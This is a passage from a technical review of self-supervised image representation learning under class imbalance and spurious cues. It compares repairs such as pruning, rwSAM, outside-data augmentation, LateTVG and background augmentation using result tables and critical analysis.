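| CIFAR-10-LT | 10 | 79.25% | 84.92% | 3.42 | 2.99 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 50 | 75.58% | 83.60% | 3.92 | 3.35 |
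| CIFAR-10-LT | 100 | 74.24% | 81.31% | 5.69 | 5.62 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 10 | 51.21% | 56.33% | 2.45 | 1.37 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 50 | 49.32% | 56.12% | 4.95 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | 47.12% | 54.93% | 7.11 | 4.38 |
| ImageNet-LT | 256 | 63.21% | 65.12% | 8.47 | 7.21 |

On CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 100, accuracy rose by 7.1 points, but the common classes gained about as much as the rare ones, so the gap between them hardly changed. The CIFAR-100-LT results fit the theory better. At the same ratio, the rare classes gained 2.7 points more than the common ones, which is well above the variation between runs.

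Pruning improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 much more when the data were imbalanced, but the imbalanced datasets were also smaller. Pruning limits what a network can memorise, and memorisation is a bigger problem in small datasets. Researchers could separate the effects of imbalance and size by using pruning when training on a balanced dataset of about 12,400 images, the size of the imbalanced version with a ratio of 100. If accuracy rose by about 7 points there too, imbalance would not be the reason pruning works.

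### Reducing memorisation of rare examples

Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the encoder memorises rare examples instead of learning features that carry over to new images. Their repair, rwSAM, builds on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which steers training towards weights that can change slightly while the loss stays low. Networks trained this way tend to do better on new data.

Because rwSAM has no labels, it treats an image as rare if few other images have similar representations. The weight of image i is

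$$w_i=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}K\big(f(x_i)-f(x_j)\big)\Big)^{-a}$$

where K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when two representations coincide, and a is a positive number. The method then finds the small change to the network's weights that most increases the weighted loss, and minimises the ordinary loss at that point:

$$\min_{\phi}\ L(\phi+\epsilon_w),\qquad \epsilon_w=\underset{\lVert\epsilon\rVert<r}{\arg\max}\ \epsilon\cdot\nabla L_w(\phi)$$

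φ is the network's weights, r limits the size of the change, L is the ordinary average loss and L_w is the weighted one. The image weights affect only the choice of ε_w, so rwSAM smooths the loss more for rare images without counting them more heavily in the loss itself.

| CIFAR-10 with SimSiam | Accuracy, five common and five rare classes | Excess loss on new images, rare classes | Accuracy, exponentially declining class sizes |
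|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced, ordinary training | 84.3% | 0.081 | 81.4% |
| Imbalanced, SAM without image weights | 84.7% | 0.075 | 82.1% |
| Imbalanced, rwSAM | 85.6% | 0.066 | 82.7% |
| Balanced, ordinary training | 85.8% | 0.037 | 82.0% |

In the first setting, rwSAM recovered 1.3 of the 1.5 accuracy points lost to imbalance. But the excess loss, the sign of memorisation, fell only about a third of the way to its level under balanced training. If memorisation of rare examples had caused the whole drop in accuracy, closing a third of that gap should not have recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. In the second setting, plain SAM, which treats all images alike, already matched balanced training.

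rwSAM also raised MoCo v2's average accuracy after fine-tuning on birds, cars, aircraft and pets from 80.3% to 81.4%, even though training on ImageNet-LT had not lowered accuracy on these tasks. A fairer test of whether rwSAM corrects the effects of imbalance would also apply SAM to the balanced data.

A method that finds rare images by looking for those with few close neighbours could also miss the images that imbalance has harmed most. If rare car images are embedded among truck images, they have many close neighbours, so the method would give them a low weight.

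### Adding images from elsewhere

Another repair fills sparse regions with images from other datasets. In *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset*, Hoang and colleagues (2025) grouped the training images into clusters and estimated how sparse each cluster was. They then chose 10,000 images from a pool of 300,000 unrelated ones, with more for sparser clusters, and updated the selection every 25 epochs.

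The first stage trained an encoder on both the original images and the outside ones. It treated each image's three nearest neighbours as additional positives and added a loss that separates the two sets. The second stage trained a new encoder on the original images only, using the first encoder to select the positives and negatives.

On CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, accuracy rose from 75.34% to 90.26%. The paper added the parts one at a time, which helps separate their effects. In the table, "spread" means the standard deviation of accuracy across common, middle and rare classes.

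| Training | Accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 75.34% | 5.11 |
| With outside images | 84.71% | 2.88 |
| With nearest neighbours as positives too | 88.45% | 2.80 |
| With the second stage too | 90.26% | 2.71 |
| SimCLR on balanced data of the same size | 84.62% | 1.87 |

Almost all of the reduction in spread came with the outside images, which also raised accuracy to the balanced level. The later additions raised accuracy by another 5.6 points but hardly changed the spread between classes, so most of that extra gain reflects a better training method rather than the removal of imbalance.

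The outside images also made the dataset about 80% larger, so the improvement could come from more data as well as from better balance. Results on ImageNet-100-LT, a long-tailed subset of 100 ImageNet classes, suggest that both matter. Jiang and colleagues reported 65.5% accuracy and a spread of 4.04 for SimCLR without outside images. Training with randomly chosen outside images gave 70.0% and 4.77, and an earlier method that also targets rare classes gave 72.2% and 3.48. More data seems to have raised overall accuracy, while choosing images for sparse regions narrowed the differences between classes.

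### Balancing the groups does not remove a cue

The simplest explanation for the distortion caused by spurious cues is that too few images show cue and class disagreeing. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this in 2024 by using cue and class labels to balance the groups before training SimSiam. They tried three methods: matching the group sizes in the validation set, discarding images from large groups, and repeating images from small ones. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points.

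| Training data | CelebA | Coloured MNIST | MetaShift | Spurious CIFAR-10 | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (accuracy) | 77.5% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 43.4% | 48.3% |
| Matched to validation set | −1.7 | −8.7 | −3.8 | −8.3 | +3.0 |
| Large groups reduced | +0.3 | −10.6 | +3.9 | −14.4 | +0.5 |
| Small groups repeated | +4.1 | −5.3 | +2.7 | −19.4 | −0.3 |

No method helped consistently, and repeating images lowered accuracy on Spurious CIFAR-10 by 19.4 points. This agrees with the four-group model, in which equal group sizes do not stop the cue from dominating.

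The failure does not prove that model, though. Discarding images shrinks the dataset, and repeating a few images many times encourages memorisation. Either effect could cancel a real benefit from balancing the data. The measurements are also noisy. The paper's main comparison gives 80.7% for ordinary training on coloured MNIST, 5.3 points above the figure in this test. That difference is as large as the apparent harm from repeating images.

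Changing how often the encoder sees each image can work on larger datasets. In *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, Zhu and colleagues (2023) did this without labels, by showing the encoder slowly learned images more often. They averaged each image's learning speed over epochs and drew the image with a probability proportional to

$$h(s_i)=\max\big(0,\ s^{*}-\gamma(s_i-s^{*})\big)$$

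where sᵢ is the average speed of image i, s* is a threshold set at a low percentile of these speeds, and γ is a number above 1. For example, if s* is 2 and γ is 1.5, an image with a speed of 1 gets a weight of 3.5, one with a speed of 3 gets 0.5, and one with a speed of 3.5 gets 0.

On corrupted CIFAR-10, this repair raised SimCLR's accuracy from 44.1% to 48.0% when the cue matched the class in 95% of images, but only from 23.0% to 24.2% when it matched in 99.5%. The gain may shrink because the model has fewer exceptions to learn from. Barlow Twins, SimSiam and DINO also improved at every level of agreement.

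The gains on photographs and X-rays were small. On CelebA, the probe found 38.9% of blond men, up from 37.2%. On a set of 377,110 chest X-rays, where age is correlated with disease, it found 34.8% of the healthy patients over 90, up from 31.6%. The method sampled blond men more often than blond women, as intended, but it would also sample mislabelled files, blurred pictures and other images that are slow to learn for reasons unrelated to the cue.

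### Pruning only the late layers

After resampling failed, Hamidieh and colleagues proposed LateTVG, which changes how training compares the two copies of an image. One copy goes through the full encoder, and the other goes through a version with the smallest weights pruned, but only in layers beyond a chosen depth. The encoder must therefore produce representations that stay similar when its last layers are pruned.

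The reasoning is that cues and core features both tend to be in late layers, and that pruning affects images from small groups more than others. The next table shows worst-group accuracy with the repair and the gain over ordinary training, in percentage points.

| Dataset | SimSiam with LateTVG | Gain | SimCLR with LateTVG | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 83.1% | +5.6 | 82.2% | +5.5 |
| Coloured MNIST | 83.1% | +2.4 | 83.8% | +2.1 |
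| MetaShift | 79.6% | +37.3 | 59.3% | +13.8 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 61.4% | +18.0 | 40.4% | +3.9 |
| Waterbirds | 56.3% | +8.0 | 55.4% | +11.6 |

These gains are much larger than those from resampling, and the encoder needed no labels. The probe still needed them because its training data had to be balanced. Choosing the depth and the amount of pruning by worst-group accuracy would also require some images with known groups.

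Hamidieh and colleagues repeated their connectivity test to check whether the repair works by reducing overlap between classes that share a cue. If it does, a classifier should now tell those classes apart more easily.

| Dataset | Error when only the class differs, before and after | Error when only the cue differs, before and after | Gain in worst-group accuracy with SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
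| CelebA | 18.9% → 15.8% | 15.7% → 17.9% | 5.6 |
| Coloured MNIST | 37.3% → 34.8% | 3.2% → 3.8% | 2.4 |
| MetaShift | 28.6% → 27.3% | 21.4% → 27.3% | 37.3 |
| Waterbirds | 44.9% → 44.6% | 9.4% → 13.5% | 8.0 |

All the changes are in the predicted direction, but most are small. On MetaShift, worst-group accuracy rose by 37.3 points, while the error in telling cats from dogs in the same setting fell by only 1.3. The ordinary encoder was close to chance on that dataset, so LateTVG may have fixed a more general failure of training.

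LateTVG's gains were larger on datasets where the cue became harder to recognise, but not on those where the classes became easier to distinguish. This suggests that LateTVG works more by hiding the cue than by separating the classes better. With only four datasets, though, the pattern could be a coincidence.

### What a repair must know about the cue

Repairs that need no information about the spurious cue rely on a guess about where it is, and that guess can be wrong. Targeting a known cue avoids this problem but does nothing about other cues.

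| Repair | What it needs to know | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing groups | Cue and class of every training image | Discards or repeats images |
| LateTVG | Nothing while training the encoder | Depth and amount of pruning need tuning |
| Learning-speed sampling | Nothing, but assumes exceptions are slow to learn | Favours all slow images, including faulty ones |
| Spectral regularisation | Nothing, but assumes the cue dominates the representations | Can weaken a dominant core feature |
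| Background augmentation | That the background is the cue, and where the object is | Needs an outline of the object in each image |
| Fine-tuning pathology encoders | That scanners and stains are the cue | Extra training for each encoder |

Spectral regularisation, which Ghanooni and colleagues proposed in 2025, encourages representations to vary equally in all directions. Suppose one dimension of a representation is +3 or −3 depending on the background, and another is +1 or −1 depending on the kind of bird. Two different kinds of bird on the same background then have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and two birds of the same kind on different backgrounds have −0.8. If regularisation makes the two features equally strong, both similarities become 0. The background then no longer dominates, but regularisation cannot restore a feature that the encoder never learned.

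The paper reports consistent gains in robustness and transfer for SimCLR and SimSiam. These gains fit the earlier finding that lowering the rank of SimCLR's representations hurt accuracy on images where the cue's usual pattern did not hold. But more varied representations can help a probe for many reasons, so the gains do not show that the dominant directions contained the cue.

Background augmentation changes the suspected cue directly. Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, trained a network without human labels to find the main object in each image. They then tested replacing the background with grey, replacing it with another image's background, and adding a negative that kept the anchor's background but had part of another image filling the outline of its object.

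Changing the backgrounds raises the loss for an encoder that represents only the background. Normally the anchor and its partner share a background, so their similarity is 1. With τ = 0.5 and two negatives that have other backgrounds and a similarity of 0 to the anchor, the loss is 0.24. If the partner gets a new background and one negative gets the anchor's, the loss rises to 2.24. The background is now misleading, so the encoder has to use the object to reduce the loss.

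The new backgrounds improved ImageNet accuracy by about 1–2% for MoCo v2, BYOL and SwAV, and by up to 4.2% when labels were scarce. They also made the encoders more robust on images with mismatched backgrounds. Accuracy did not improve for supervised training or for RotNet, which learns to predict how far an image has been rotated. These two comparisons strengthen the explanation, because if the new backgrounds helped only by making the images more varied, supervised training and RotNet might have improved too.

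For pathology encoders, the spurious cue is the hospital's signature rather than the background. In July 2026, Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten encoders to reduce the effect of scanners and stains. Every encoder became more robust, and the average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Performance on other tasks mostly improved too, including the prediction of gene activity for nine of the ten encoders. H0-mini did slightly worse on a benchmark of tile-level tasks.

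### Why better accuracy does not prove the cause

Three of these repairs use pruning, but there is a different explanation for why each one works. According to Jiang and colleagues, pruning identifies images that the encoder has not learned well. Liao and colleagues attribute its success to neurons that specialise in rare features, and Hamidieh and colleagues attribute it to features in the late layers. Pruning could also reduce memorisation. All four explanations predict higher accuracy, so an improvement in accuracy does not show which is correct.

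A better test compares a repair's effect on imbalanced data with its effect on balanced data:

$$\big(A_{\text{imb, repaired}}-A_{\text{imb}}\big)-\big(A_{\text{bal, repaired}}-A_{\text{bal}}\big)$$

Here A is accuracy, and the balanced dataset should have the same number of images as the imbalanced one. Any improvement that is equally large on both datasets cancels out. Jiang and colleagues also applied their method to the full, balanced CIFAR datasets, where it added 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on CIFAR-100. Subtracting these from the gains on long-tailed data leaves 6.1 and 4.9 points. The full datasets have four to five times as many images as the long-tailed ones, so these differences are overestimates if pruning helps small datasets more.

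A failed repair can be just as ambiguous. Giving rare images more weight might be the right idea but fail because the method picks the wrong images or repeats a few of them too often. Evidence for a proposed cause is convincing when the repair changes that cause and accuracy improves most where the change is largest. The results for rwSAM and LateTVG do not fit that pattern well.

### Which repairs restored class separation

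In 2023, Maity and colleagues pointed out that researchers had judged earlier repairs for imbalance only by accuracy, which can improve without restoring the distances between classes. They measured those distances for boosted contrastive learning, a 2022 method that treats hard-to-memorise images as likely to be rare and augments them more strongly.

| CIFAR-10 with SimCLR | Harm ratio before | Harm ratio after | Accuracy still lost through the encoder |
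|---|---|---|---|
| Cars rare | 0.78 | 0.83 | 5.3 points |
| Trucks rare | 0.83 | 0.90 | 3.7 points |

A ratio of 1 would mean full recovery, so the method restored 22% of the lost distance when cars were rare and 39% when trucks were rare. Accuracy also recovered only partly, since each class had lost at least 7.9 points before the repair. Stronger augmentation may limit the benefit, because heavily altered pictures of cars and trucks can look more alike. Maity and colleagues suggest combining extra weight for rare groups with direct changes to the links between groups, but both would normally require group labels.

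Hoang and colleagues also measured separation with the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares how spread out each class is with its distance from the class it overlaps most. Lower scores mean better separation. On CIFAR-10-LT, their method scored 2.21, a clear improvement over the 3.38 of an earlier method that also used outside images. But the comparison did not include an encoder trained on balanced data, and an average over ten classes cannot show whether cars regained their distance from trucks.

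Fine-tuning the pathology encoders produced the largest change in how representations group together. The adjusted Rand index, which measured how well clusters of Phikon-v2's representations matched given labels, fell from 0.46 to 0.01 for hospital and rose from 0.00 to 0.67 for the presence of cancer. None of the five hospitals had contributed images to the fine-tuning, so the change carried over to new sources.

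Even this repair worked better for some encoders than for others. On the same lymph-node tiles, the robustness index rose from 0.019 to 0.702 for Phikon-v2 but only from 0.011 to 0.244 for the older Phikon. Among neighbours in Phikon's representations that shared either a tile's hospital or its class, but not both, about three times as many still shared the hospital as the class.
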